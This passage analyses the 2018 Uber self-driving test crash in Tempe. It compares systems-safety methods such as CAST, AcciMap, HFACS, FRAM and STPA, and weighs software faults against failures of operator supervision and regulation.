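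One weakness of the NTSB's remedy is that a company can describe controls it does not use. In 2017 ATG could truthfully have reported that it banned phones, trained its operators and had a camera facing each of them. An evaluator would have learned much more by asking for records of the checks, which ATG could not produce even for the investigators. A report would have helped only if NHTSA had questioned ATG closely about it, so the second recommendation matters more than the first.

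The NTSB raised the issue again in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, a response to a federal consultation on automated driving. It listed state oversight and risk management for public-road testing among eight foundational issues. NHTSA now requires reports of certain crashes under a 2021 order, which gives it feedback after a collision. In its April 2026 update, however, the NTSB still stated that no federal rule requires companies to manage safety risks when they test automated driving systems on public roads.

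## What do systems methods find when they are applied to the crash?

Researchers who apply systems methods to the Tempe crash find weaknesses at every level, from the car's software to the lack of national rules for testing. They emphasise different weaknesses, only partly because they use different methods. The broadest comparison of methods appeared before the NTSB's final report, and its errors about the braking and the street lighting show how much an analysis depends on the facts it uses.

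### The steps of CAST

Leveson's method for analysing a past accident with STAMP is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), and she published a handbook for it in 2019. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, divide CAST into five steps. Joel Parker Henderson's online summary of the handbook, *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, lists what analysts do in each:

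1. Assemble the basic information. Analysts decide where the system's boundary lies and name the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraint that should have prevented the hazard. They list the events without drawing conclusions or blaming anyone.
2. Draw the control structure that existed for this type of hazard.
3. Examine each controller. Analysts ask what it contributed, what was wrong with its process model and why its actions seemed right at the time.
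4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, economic pressure or gradual change.
5. Recommend changes, make somebody responsible for each one and set up feedback to show whether it worked.

The first step leaves the analyst a lot of freedom. In Tempe, the loss is Herzberg's death. One reasonable description of the hazard is a test car on course to hit somebody while neither the software nor a person is ready to stop it. The matching constraint is that something must always be able to stop the car when the ADS is wrong about the road ahead. This description brings the braking design, the operator and everyone who supervised her into the analysis. An analyst who instead described the hazard as an ADS that does not recognise a pedestrian would focus much more on the classifier.

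In the third step, analysts try to explain decisions instead of just listing errors. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn that people who believe in a single root cause get "an illusion of control" and then fix one symptom after another without changing the process that produces them.

### A worked example

The table below applies the third step to seven controllers, using facts mostly from the NTSB's final report. It is an original example, not an analysis by Leveson, the NTSB or Stanton. "Inferred" marks a belief that nobody stated but that fits what the controller did.

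| Controller | Responsibility | Inadequate control action | Missing feedback | Process-model flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Keep the car clear of other road users | Did not brake hard | Earlier positions, discarded when the label changed | The object would stay put or follow its lane |
| Operator | Watch the road and the ADS, and take over in an emergency | Began to steer only at the last moment | A prompt alert | The ADS would cope (inferred) |
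| Supervisors | Make sure operators followed the rules | Did not stop her using a phone | Regular review of operator video | No complaint meant no problem (inferred) |
| ATG management | Keep the risk of testing acceptable | Restricted braking and removed the second operator | Records of operator checks, prompt review of incidents | A lone operator would catch the software's errors |
| Volvo | Supply a car with working safety systems | Let ATG switch off its AEB | None reported on how ATG replaced the protection | Not known |
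| Arizona | Protect the public during road tests | Did not require an application or a safety plan | How ATG supervised its operators | A person in the driver's seat was protection enough (inferred) |
| NHTSA | Set safety standards for vehicles | Left safety self-assessments voluntary | A self-assessment from ATG before the crash | Developers would manage the risk without a rule (inferred) |

The last column becomes less certain for parties further from the car. An analyst can infer what an operator expected from where she was looking, but inferring what a state government believed from a rule it did not write takes much more guesswork. CAST analyses of other accidents have the same gap. Wong and Pawlicki summarise one about a radiotherapy error in which therapists used the wrong reference image to position a patient. Their table gives process-model flaws for the therapists and the treatment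 planner, but only "Not described" for the department manager and the manufacturers.

Volvo's row is the weakest because it is unclear whether a supplier had any duty to supervise ATG's testing, and because the conflict between the two companies' radars was a technical reason to switch the AEB off. An analyst could reasonably leave Volvo out of the hierarchy and treat the AEB as equipment that ATG controlled.

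The fourth step, looking across the rows, produces the most useful result because it shows how the controllers relied on each other, which a separate list of each one's faults would not. ATG relied on the operator to compensate for the software's shortcomings, while the operator apparently relied on the software to compensate for hers. Arizona relied on a person being in the car, and NHTSA relied on developers to look after their own tests. Each assumed something about another controller, and the feedback that could have corrected the assumption was missing or unread.

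However, the number of entries proves very little, because analysts tend to fill in every row when a table has a column for missing feedback. The missing feedback listed for NHTSA probably mattered least, since nobody evaluated the self-assessments.

### Stanton's eight analyses

Few CAST studies of the crash have been published. The main one is part of a larger comparison that Stanton wrote in March 2019 for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity. The UK government had announced £480,000 for the foundation to lead a trial of new approaches to investigating road collisions, and Stanton's task was to recommend a method. Stanton compared eight methods by applying each to the Tempe crash.

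AcciMap, one of these methods, comes from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued in 1997 that people and organisations drift towards unsafe behaviour as they try to save effort and money. The analyst arranges decisions, failures and events in levels, from government down to equipment, and draws arrows to show which influenced which. In a CAST diagram, the arrows show only control actions, which point down, and feedback, which points up.

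Stanton's AcciMap has eight levels. The top two list the lack of international and national standards for automated driving. Levels further down include Uber's dispute with California over permits, the Arizona governor's encouragement to test there, the decision to disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and the use of one driver on eight-hour shifts. The lowest levels cover the last moments before the collision and the small, unlit sign on the median. Stanton drew recommendations from every level, including test permits, two drivers with dual controls, working automatic emergency braking, better street lighting, and phones kept in the glovebox.

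The STAMP–CAST analysis includes many of the same items but classifies each by type of flaw. Its diagram lists 14 flaws, including the lack of rules for testing, poor training against phone use and Volvo's willingness to let Uber disable the AEB. Stanton concluded that failures occurred at all levels and had to do "mainly with control rather than feedback".

Fault tree analysis, developed at Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s, is closer to a chain of events. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with logical gates. An "AND" gate means that the event above it occurs only if every event below it does. Stanton's tree has three main branches: Herzberg crosses at an unsuitable place, the AEB does not activate, and the driver intervenes too late.

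Stanton used only AND gates because the tree describes an accident that had already happened. Taken literally, this makes every item necessary. For example, the tree lists the driver's duty to monitor the centre console display as a cause of the late intervention, which implies that she would have intervened in time without that duty. She did have the duty, but nothing in the evidence suggests that it was necessary for the late intervention, since she was not using the display before the crash.

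HFACS (the Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme) is a checklist of failure types that Shappell and Wiegmann developed for aviation. It groups failures into organisational influences, supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Stanton found failures in all four categories. The unsafe acts were Herzberg's decision not to use the crosswalk, the driver's loss of awareness of the road, and her alleged viewing of a television show. Stanton classed the software's misclassification as a precondition, part of the "technological environment" in which people acted, even though the software was controlling the car.

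FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) starts from the idea that performance always varies and that ordinary variations can combine to cause an accident. The analyst lists the functions a system has to perform and looks for abnormal ones. Stanton identified 13 functions and found that seven had departed from normal. Of these, Herzberg's were reading the sign, finding a safe place to cross and checking for traffic. The other four were classifying obstacles, warning the driver, monitoring the road and controlling the car.

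These five analyses cover the same crash, but they treat the software and the supervision of operators very differently.

| Method | Highest level included | Where the misclassification appears | What it includes about managing operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Uber's engineers and shift design | Nowhere | Long shifts, working alone |
| HFACS | Uber as an organisation | A precondition for human error | Too many tasks, failure to identify risky behaviour |
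| FRAM | The car and the people on the road | One of seven abnormal functions | Nothing |
| AcciMap | International standards | An event shortly before the collision | Long shifts with one driver |
| STAMP–CAST | International standards | An "unidentified hazard" | Poor training and procedures on phone use |

The fault tree leaves out the classifier entirely, even though it is an older, more component-focused method. FRAM includes the classifier but nothing about the company, even though it is a systems method based on the idea that accidents come from interactions. HFACS comes closest to the NTSB's later criticism of how ATG oversaw its operators, probably because its checklist has a heading for inadequate supervision.

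### What the final report changed

Stanton published a journal version of the comparison in *Safety Science* with Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Maggie Stanton. It appeared online in July 2019, and they again recommended AcciMap. The NTSB adopted its final report that November, too late for either version. Stanton's original timeline relies on the Board's four-page preliminary report and on news stories from the months after the crash.

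Like many journalists, Stanton treats Volvo's AEB and Uber's own emergency braking as one system, writing that the car's software tried to activate the AEB but could not because Uber's engineers had disabled it. Stanton's analyses also omit action suppression and the rule against braking only to make a crash less severe. This is a serious gap in a CAST analysis, because those rules determined what the ADS did once its process model showed a collision ahead.

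The error about lighting has a different explanation. Stanton described the road as unlit, suggested that this might have kept Herzberg from seeing the sign, and recommended better highway lighting. The NTSB's final report states that street lighting illuminated the road, but Stanton's analysis also contradicted one of its own sources, the NTSB's preliminary report, which had already stated that roadway lighting was present. The mistake appears in several of the eight analyses. Applying more methods did not catch it because they all started from the same account of the crash.

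The HFACS finding that the operator had too many tasks also looks doubtful. Stanton listed six duties, including monitoring the road, the instruments and the display, but the ADS left the operator with very little to do. Removing the tagging task would help an overloaded operator but might leave a bored one with even less to keep her attention on the drive.

The claim that the failures were mainly about control matters most for preventing another crash. Only one of the 14 flaws in the STAMP–CAST diagram, the missing warning to the driver, is clearly about feedback. The final report adds another feedback problem, which is that ATG seldom reviewed the operator video. Uber's supervisors appear in Stanton's diagram at the same level as the police, but the flaw listed for that level is that police had not arrested Herzberg for being under the influence of drugs.

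The lost tracking history is also a problem for the claim, though a less clear one. The software received Herzberg's positions but then stopped using them. Under STAMP, an analyst could call this either a failure of feedback or a badly designed process model.

Stanton's own work contains more evidence against the claim. Another of the eight methods, EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), represents an accident as networks of tasks, information and people, and shows which parts of those networks performed badly. With it, Stanton found problems in nine of the 16 tasks. One was that the vehicle did not monitor the driver's alertness, which is a lack of feedback about the operator.

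In Stanton's defence, control and feedback are often hard to separate. A supervisor who does not watch the video lacks feedback about the operator, but the company has also failed to make the supervisor watch it, which is a failure of control. Counting flaws of each kind is therefore not very informative, but the distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Stanton's diagram suggests better training and procedures on phone use, but ATG had already banned phone use and needed to find out whether operators were obeying the ban.

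Stanton warned that the facts might change, but thought this was unlikely to affect the comparison of methods. That is fair for a criterion such as ease of use, but changed facts could still undermine the conclusions about the crash. For an analyst today, the comparison is therefore better evidence about the methods than about Tempe.

### Why three experts preferred AcciMap

Stanton, Salmon and Walker, all human-factors researchers, rated the eight methods. Some of their ratings are shown below.

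| Criterion | AcciMap | Fault tree | HFACS | FRAM | STAMP–CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | High | Medium | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Evidence of validity | Medium | High | Medium | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Ease of use | High | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Time needed | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Suitability for road accidents | High | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

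Only AcciMap and STAMP–CAST covered all six levels of the system, from equipment to government policy. AcciMap also covered six of seven principles about how accidents happen, more than any other method. But those principles come from Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and Stanton concedes that its good score is "no surprise".

The three raters often worked together, so their agreement is less informative than agreement among strangers would be. The study gives one rating for each method and criterion and does not report how often the raters disagreed. However, they do not seem to have favoured their own work. They recommended a method other than EAST, even though Stanton had helped to develop the version of EAST in the comparison and the three had written a book about EAST in 2018.

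Reliability here means whether different analysts reach the same result from the same facts. Anyone can test that for any method, so "not applicable" is a strange rating. It most likely means that the experts knew of no suitable evidence, which leaves open whether STAMP–CAST is reliable. AcciMap received only "medium", and Stanton recommended testing its reliability and validity once investigators had been trained to use it.

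A reliable method can also leave out something important. If ten analysts all drew Stanton's fault tree, the method would be perfectly reliable, but all ten would have omitted the classifier.

The ratings for practicality may not apply outside road safety. Wong and Pawlicki report that healthcare staff found AcciMap fairly intuitive to learn, but that it can be time-consuming. They agree with Stanton that CAST is demanding, because many practitioners don't know its systems concepts and the control structure is hard to draw. These are good reasons for a police force that investigates many ordinary collisions to choose AcciMap, but they matter less for a long federal investigation of a single fatal crash.

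### Hidden biases and sources of risk

The final report was available for two later studies. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, Appicharla's 2024 paper for the International Council on Systems Engineering, combined two older methods with Rasmussen's framework. The first, MORT (the Management Oversight and Risk Tree), is a guide to possible failures of management and control. The second is James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an organisation's defences are slices of cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up. Appicharla added research on biases in judgement to find hidden weaknesses at every level.

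One bias Appicharla discusses is "techno-solutionism", treating a problem as purely technical and overlooking the people and organisations around the machine. Appicharla also argues that developers should write a *concept of operations*, a document describing how an organisation intends to use its people and technology together. Writing one could have exposed the same gap in ATG's emergency braking that a competent risk assessment could have found.

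The biases are harder to verify. Appicharla's study used publicly available documents, which can show that ATG had no adequate risk assessment but not which bias, if any, was responsible. Managers might have overlooked the risk, or they might have seen and accepted it to keep more cars on the road. Calling both a bias hides a difference that matters for prevention, since training might help managers who overlook a risk, but those who knowingly accept it need someone with the authority to overrule them.

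In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (*Risk Analysis*, 2022), Carl Macrae compared passages in the public investigation reports on Tempe instead of starting from an existing accident model. He grouped the problems they described into five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know) and cultural. The resulting framework, SOTEC, is named after their initials.

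SOTEC gives knowledge its own category, which suits this crash because ATG had video it did not watch and Arizona had not asked how ATG supervised its operators. But because Macrae derived the categories from this crash, their fit with it is not independent evidence that they are the right ones. Applying them to a different accident would be a fairer test. SOTEC classifies sources of risk but, unlike a CAST diagram, does not show who should have acted on whom. An investigator who wants to assign a remedy to a particular organisation would still need something like a control structure.

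### Where the methods agree and differ

All of these studies conclude that the crash had more than one cause. Stanton's eight analyses also agree that Uber's decision to disable the AEB and the operator's inattention both contributed, and the NTSB's findings support this. But the agreement among the eight adds little evidence, because one researcher produced them all from the same facts. Appicharla and Macrae worked separately from Stanton, but they too relied on published investigations. Appicharla acknowledges this limitation and notes that the accident report is the main input to such studies, so any evidence investigators did not collect will usually be missing from every later analysis.

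Ideas about how accidents happen shaped the NTSB's investigation. Appicharla observes that the Board's recommendations implicitly follow Rasmussen's framework, since they address several levels of the system. If so, a later analyst who uses the same framework and finds failures at several levels is partly rediscovering how the NTSB structured its report.

The methods differ more clearly in the remedies they tend to lead to. The Swiss cheese model points towards adding defences or closing their holes, and the NTSB similarly wrote that Volvo's AEB would have been a "layer of safety redundancy". Wong and Pawlicki explain why users of systems methods are more cautious about extra layers. When a backup prevents an accident, people rarely notice that the main defence has failed, so that defence can keep getting worse. Two layers can also fail for the same reason.

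Both arguments apply to Tempe, but not equally to each safeguard. A second operator would watch the same software succeed on the same trips, so both operators could become complacent. Volvo's AEB worked independently of the ADS, so it was much less likely to fail at the same moment. But if the AEB had stopped the car, ATG would have learned about the weakness in its own software only if somebody had examined the incident. The lesson from the systems methods is to add the layer and check how often it has to act.

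### How much depends on the analyst?

The best test would be to give several teams the same evidence and compare their results. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*, came close to this at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After introductory seminars, staff in groups of two to five applied CAST to two real events from the nuclear industry and compared their findings with the official investigations. Participants noted that most of their CAST findings were missing from the official results, including the reasons for unsafe actions and mistaken engineering assumptions.

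Groups of about four or more people produced the most consistent results, which suggests that a CAST analysis by one person, like the table above, deserves extra caution. But Thomas and colleagues give no figure for consistency, and an expert reviewed each group's work with all the groups after every step. This would tend to make their results more alike, so the trial cannot show how closely the groups would have agreed if they had worked separately.

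Most published studies reach agreement by discussion. Hamim, Hasanat-E-Rabbi and colleagues, including Stanton, applied AcciMap and STAMP–CAST to a train–van collision that killed six people in Bangladesh (*Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation*, 2022). For each method, the researchers reviewed a draft and settled their disagreements, and the head of the original investigation then approved the final version. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, and somebody checking Stanton's account of Tempe this way might have noticed the street lamps. It does not measure reliability, though, because readers see only the agreed version and cannot tell how much the analysts first disagreed.

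Hamim and colleagues concluded that the methods complement each other and together support a fuller set of recommendations. Wong and Pawlicki report that healthcare studies found more causal factors with CAST than with root cause analysis, a common method that traces an accident back through a sequence of events. A longer list of factors can help if an investigator would otherwise consider only the operator. But it can also include more factors that made no difference, and none of these studies shows that organisations that acted on a longer list had fewer accidents.

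Researchers have not settled on one method. *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies* reviews AcciMap, HFACS, STAMP–CAST and FRAM, then proposes a new model. For Tempe, another model would probably add less than a proper test of the existing ones. Several teams could analyse the NTSB's public records independently, then compare the causes they found and the changes they recommended. If teams using the same method disagreed as much as teams using different ones, the choice of method would matter less than who applied it.

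## Was this a machine-learning failure or a control failure?

Most analyses of the Tempe crash list failures at several levels without saying which matters most. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* reproduces one such account, which finds failures in the AI component, the workflow, the human-machine interface and the operator. A company with limited time and money has to decide which to repair first. On the evidence from Tempe, a developer of experimental software should start with the safeguards meant to contain the software's errors, although there is a serious case for starting with the software.

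### The component explanation

Uber's car could have avoided Herzberg with ordinary braking if its software had predicted her path in time. Even a simple projection of a pedestrian's movement could have done that. The braking rules, Volvo's disabled automatic emergency braking and the operator's phone use mattered only because the perception and prediction software had already failed.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) attributes the failure to a perception system that was not robust enough to classify Herzberg consistently, although several sensors detected her. In the company's own simulation, ATG's repaired software recognised her as a pedestrian, predicted that she would cross, and avoided the crash.

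Repairing the software also has advantages over adding a backup. The car can slow early and gently instead of braking hard at the last moment, and the repair doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. ATG was developing a car that would eventually drive its routes without an operator, so it would have had to make this repair at some point.

### The control-structure explanation

The NTSB wrote that ADS development relies on machine learning and other evolving technology, and "is expected to contain errors and failures". If ATG had taught its classifier to recognise people pushing bicycles before the crash, the software would still have had other weaknesses. When one of those caused an error, the car would have had the same braking rules and the same unsupervised operator.

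Most component errors in an automated driving system cause no harm, and Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* that later stages of the system often absorb them. For example, a tracker can compensate when a detector briefly misses an object. Uber's ADS instead compounded its errors, because each time it reclassified Herzberg, it also lost its record of how she was moving.

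A rough calculation shows how software errors and missing safeguards combine. ATG's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognised somebody dangerously late once in every 5,000 trips, or ten times. If operators missed a third of these cases, about the share of driving time that the operator in the crash spent looking down, they would fail to catch roughly three. If they missed only one in 20, the expected number would fall to 0.5. ATG could have achieved the same reduction by cutting the software errors to about a seventh of their original rate.

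The arithmetic alone does not favour either repair, but ATG could have measured operator inattention much more easily than the rate of an unknown software error. It could have used a few days of the video it already had to estimate how often operators looked away, while it could learn the error rate only by waiting for the error to happen.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the argument for AI systems in general. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for classifiers, and the title means that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well its model scores. They accept that better components are necessary but argue that component tests cannot show that the whole system is safe.

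### What each change would have done

The table below lists the estimated effect of each of eight changes, made one at a time with everything else as it was on the night of the crash.

| Single change | Likely effect | Main reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Steady "pedestrian" label | Likely to prevent the crash | Even the old rules could then have predicted a crossing from her speed |
| Steady but wrong label | Unknown | The ADS called her a bicycle for a full second and still predicted a path along the lane |
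| Tracking history kept when the label changes | Unknown | Likely to prevent the crash only if the history could outweigh the assumed goal |
| Jaywalking goal | Probably none | It applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians |
| Volvo's AEB active | Likely to lessen the crash, and may have prevented it | Good results in simulation and on a test track, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors |
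| Attentive operator | Likely to lessen the crash, and may have prevented it | Enough time for an alert driver, but people supervising automation react more slowly |
| Second operator | Unknown | Would probably have stopped the television show, but nobody measured how well pairs detect hazards |
| Speed of 25 mph | Likely to lessen the crash | A much slower impact, even with the old braking rules |

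In the last row, a car travelling at 25 mph that identifies the danger 1.2 seconds before impact has about 13 metres left, but it needs about 16 metres to stop under ATG's old limits on braking and jerk. The software would therefore have treated this as an emergency too, waited a second and then not braked hard. The car would have hit Herzberg at up to 25 mph instead of 39 mph, and a person is much more likely to survive an impact at the lower speed.

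That estimate assumes that the car and Herzberg still reach the same spot at the same time. If the car had slowed to 25 mph when it entered the straight, 74 metres away, it would have arrived about 2.7 seconds later, after she had walked out of its path. If it had driven more slowly all evening, it would have been somewhere else when she crossed. The answer to a "what if" question therefore depends on what else one holds fixed.

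### Why "what if" tests cannot settle it

Consistent classification of Herzberg as a pedestrian, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, or an attentive operator would each have had a good chance of saving her without the other two. An investigator looking for single changes that would have saved her will therefore probably find at least three.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, provide a way to write this down. Their example is a forest so wet that a fire starts only if lightning strikes and somebody also drops a match. If 1 means that something happens and 0 that it does not, the fire equals the smaller of the two values:

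fire = min(lightning, match).

A simplified equation for Tempe has the same form:

death = min(late prediction, no hard automatic braking, inattentive operator).

All three values on the right were 1. Changing any of them to 0 makes the result 0, so the equation gives no reason to call one of them *the* cause. Halpern and Hitchcock also stress that a model can identify only the causes it has variables for. This equation has no variable for ATG's supervision of operators, so it cannot identify that supervision as a cause.

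Wan and colleagues use the Tempe crash to introduce a tool they built to investigate such questions automatically. The tool replays a simulated collision and replaces the output of one part of the driving software with the correct output, taken from the simulator. It begins with planning, the stage that decides what the car should do. Because no perfect planner exists to replace the real one, the tool instead gives the real planner perfect information from every other part. If the car still crashes, the tool identifies planning as the cause. Otherwise, it corrects perception, prediction, control and localisation in turn, and identifies the first whose correction prevents the collision.

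In tests on Apollo, Baidu's driving system, the tool identified the faulty component for all eight real bugs and every fault the researchers had inserted. This is useful for sending a bug to the right engineering team, but each test had only one faulty component.

In a case like Tempe, the tool's result would depend on its procedure. It would probably identify perception as the fault because it checks perception before prediction. If it checked them in the opposite order, it would probably identify prediction. It would also find no fault in the planner, even one with ATG's braking rules, because the tool gives the planner perfect information, and those rules were dangerous only when the information was late or wrong. The tool does not check the operator or Volvo's AEB.

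Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single faulty component, and defend this by noting that Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles without a disengagement. They infer that the chance of triggering a particular bug in any one mile is below 1 in 18,000, and that the chance of two independent bugs causing the same violation is closer to 1 in 18,000². That reasoning works for rare, unrelated faults, but not for ATG's braking rules, disabled AEB and use of lone operators, which were all present on every trip.

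### Other ways to locate the failure

People usually single out one cause, even when several factors were necessary. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a homeowner whose flowers die in hot, dry weather while a neighbour fails to water them. Either rain or watering would have saved the flowers, yet people disagree about whether the neighbour caused their death. Halpern and Hitchcock attribute such disagreements to different views of what is normal, which includes what usually happens, what rules require and how a machine is supposed to work. In the earlier *Cause and Norm* (2009), Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued that the role of norms helps show why people make these judgements. They suggested that people single out a cause to find a good place to intervene.

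One common test is to ask who or what departed from its specification. The operator did, because ATG had told her to watch the road and had banned phones. Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did. But action suppression and the tracking reset worked as ATG had designed them, and ATG and Volvo had agreed that Volvo's AEB would be off. The test therefore identifies the people closest to the impact and misses most of the design.

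It is unclear whether the classifier failed, because developers usually judge a learned classifier by its average accuracy over many examples, and a single error does not necessarily mean that its average was too low. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* proposes that engineers state formally what a perception system assumes and guarantees. ATG could have required, for instance, that any object near the car's lane keep the same label for at least a second. The labels in Tempe would clearly have broken that rule. But somebody at ATG would have had to write the rule, check the recordings against it and stop the cars if the software kept breaking it, so even this way of blaming the component relies on a working control structure.

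A better test for preventing deaths is whether a repair also protects people from errors nobody has yet identified. ATG's records include a collision from before the fatal crash, in which a car driving itself hit a bent bollard that stuck out of a bicycle lane into its path. Neither a jaywalking goal nor a movement history would have helped with a stationary bollard. Even Volvo's AEB might not have reacted, because it was not designed to detect bollards. An attentive operator could have braked, and a lower speed would have made the impact less severe.

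On this test, retraining the classifier on people pushing bicycles is one of the narrowest repairs. Keeping the tracking history is broader because it helps with any moving object whose label keeps changing. An independent AEB system protects against many errors about road users ahead of the car. A lower speed and an attentive operator protect against the most kinds of error, although an operator may be distracted by a phone.

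It also matters who could have known about the danger and acted on it. The operator could have seen Herzberg, but had only seconds to respond. ATG had more information and more power to change the test than any other party, and it had months to act. It knew that people crossed its routes away from crosswalks, it had caught other operators using phones, and it chose both the braking rules and the number of people in the car.

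But a company can have information without understanding it. Ryan et al., who model which people and organisations were responsible for what before the crash, cite an analysis that found that learning from test data was delayed because there was too much of it. ATG might reasonably have missed a pattern of unstable labels among millions of detections, but missing an operator who repeatedly looked down is harder to excuse.

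The last two tests are more useful to a company that wants to prevent another death, and both favour the control-structure explanation. The software repairs are still necessary. Keeping the tracking history does well on both tests because it addresses a whole class of errors and ATG's engineers could have anticipated the need for it.

### When the parts work and the design is wrong

The tracking reset is hard to assign to either explanation. It was part of the prediction software, so a component explanation can include it. But nothing malfunctioned, because the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history as designed. Car engineers classify such cases under "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards from a system that works as intended but is not good enough for the situation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that investigators of a 2023 crash involving a Cruise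 robotaxi likewise identified no hardware or software failure.

One way to find these hazards before a crash is to look for situations that exceed a component's limits or that people handle badly (*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, 2025). ATG could easily have anticipated a person crossing outside a crosswalk, since its operator training already covered jaywalking pedestrians.

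*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an article on governing automated vehicles, offers a reading of Tempe that falls between the two explanations. It argues that the car had no robust strategy for resolving uncertainty about what its sensors had detected and reaching a decision. It concedes that this account simplifies the crash, but the diagnosis fits the record well. The ADS reclassified Herzberg several times and kept driving at almost 45 mph.

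Engineers could have treated the changing labels themselves as a warning. The labels started to alternate 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 72 metres from Herzberg's path and travelling at 20 m/s. If it had begun to slow then at a gentle 2 m/s², it would have reached her path about 0.9 seconds later than it did, at roughly 11 m/s (24 mph). At an assumed walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have been 1.3 metres further across, near the right-hand edge of the car. The car might still have hit her or her bicycle, but at a much lower speed, and slowing this way would not have required the right label or hard braking.

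If labels change often for harmless objects, such a rule will make the car keep slowing for no good reason, and the NTSB gives no figures for how often that happened with ATG's software. But a gentle slowdown is much less dangerous to the driver behind than the sudden stops that worried ATG's engineers. The rule would change a component to contain that component's errors.

### Objections to the control-structure explanation

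Almost any accident can be attributed to inadequate control, so that explanation is useful only when it leads to narrower claims that could turn out to be false. Suppose Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked lorry one second before impact, with Volvo's AEB switched on and the operator watching the road. The car would probably still have hit her, and it would be wrong to blame ATG's supervision. In the actual crash, there were several seconds in which a working safeguard could have helped.

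Hindsight is a more serious problem. Kroll and colleagues argue that in many famous disasters, people knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act on them. This was true at ATG, but it does not show how well such warnings predict accidents, because companies that ignore similar warnings and have no accident rarely become case studies.

The component explanation is also open to the objection that it relies on hindsight. An engineer who knows that the object was a woman with a bicycle can easily see which examples the classifier needed. For either explanation, the best protection against hindsight is to analyse the system before anything goes wrong.

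Another objection is that safeguards often fail together. Operators grow complacent when automation seldom fails, so better software can make them less attentive. In the earlier calculation, if software errors halved but operators missed twice as large a share of them, just as many would go uncaught. ATG also controlled all the safeguards in Tempe. It could remove the second operator, restrict the software's braking and drive with Volvo's AEB off without needing anyone outside the company to agree that the car was still safe to test.

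Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a long-running dispute about whether extra controls reduce risk or increase it by adding complexity. They follow Leveson in arguing that a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Better still, engineers can redesign the system so that the hazard does not arise. A lower speed limit comes close to this, because it reduces the harm from a collision even when the classifier, the automatic emergency braking and the operator all fail.

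The objection about shared failure is therefore a good argument against counting safeguards as if each added the same protection, but a much weaker one against examining the control structure. An analyst has to examine that structure to find out which safeguards depend on each other.

Perception engineers may still find this unhelpful. The finding that the company lacked adequate feedback does not specify which examples to collect or how to change a neural network. Some researchers have tried to address this by extending Leveson's methods to machine learning.

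### Joining the two kinds of analysis

CAST analyses accidents that have already happened, while its counterpart, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is for systems still in development. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software with machine-learning components and describes it as working backwards from harm. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid, identify the hazards that could lead to them, turn each hazard into a constraint and design controllers to enforce the constraints. For example, if pilots may not reliably check their distance from other aircraft, engineers can add an automatic warning.

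The method's central step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways. The table applies them to hard braking by Uber's ADS to illustrate what an analysis before the crash might have contained.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example for Uber's ADS | Effect of ATG's design |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | No hard braking with a person in the car's path | Made this more likely |
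| The controller provides it when it is dangerous | Hard braking for a false alarm in traffic | Made this less likely |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts after a second of waiting | Made this more likely |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes because a label has changed | Not known |

ATG's stated reason for action suppression addressed only the second row. An analyst who filled in the whole table would have had to ask what would protect a person in the first and third rows. ATG relied on the operator for that protection, so the next step would have been to ask what happens when the operator is not watching.

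The analysis can also produce requirements for perception and prediction. If losing a moving object's history can cause hazardously late braking, the software must keep estimating the object's speed when its label changes. Engineers can implement and test this requirement. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* reports an STPA-based method for deriving safety requirements for machine-learning perception and describes a framework that uses STPA and CAST to analyse neural networks as part of a whole driving system.

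These methods still leave gaps. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system's operation, even though a model's errors can come from its training data or training process. All 31 treated each component as a single block, so none analysed the internals of a neural network.

Their extension, DeepSTPA, addresses both gaps. It adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. It also divides the network into its layers, so an analyst can ask which stage of processing might introduce an error. They demonstrate it on an emergency-braking controller that learns by trial and error, and compare the result with an ordinary STPA of emergency braking. They mainly compare how much of the system each diagram includes, reasoning that more control actions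 may reveal more hazards. The comparison does not show that a company using DeepSTPA would have fewer accidents.

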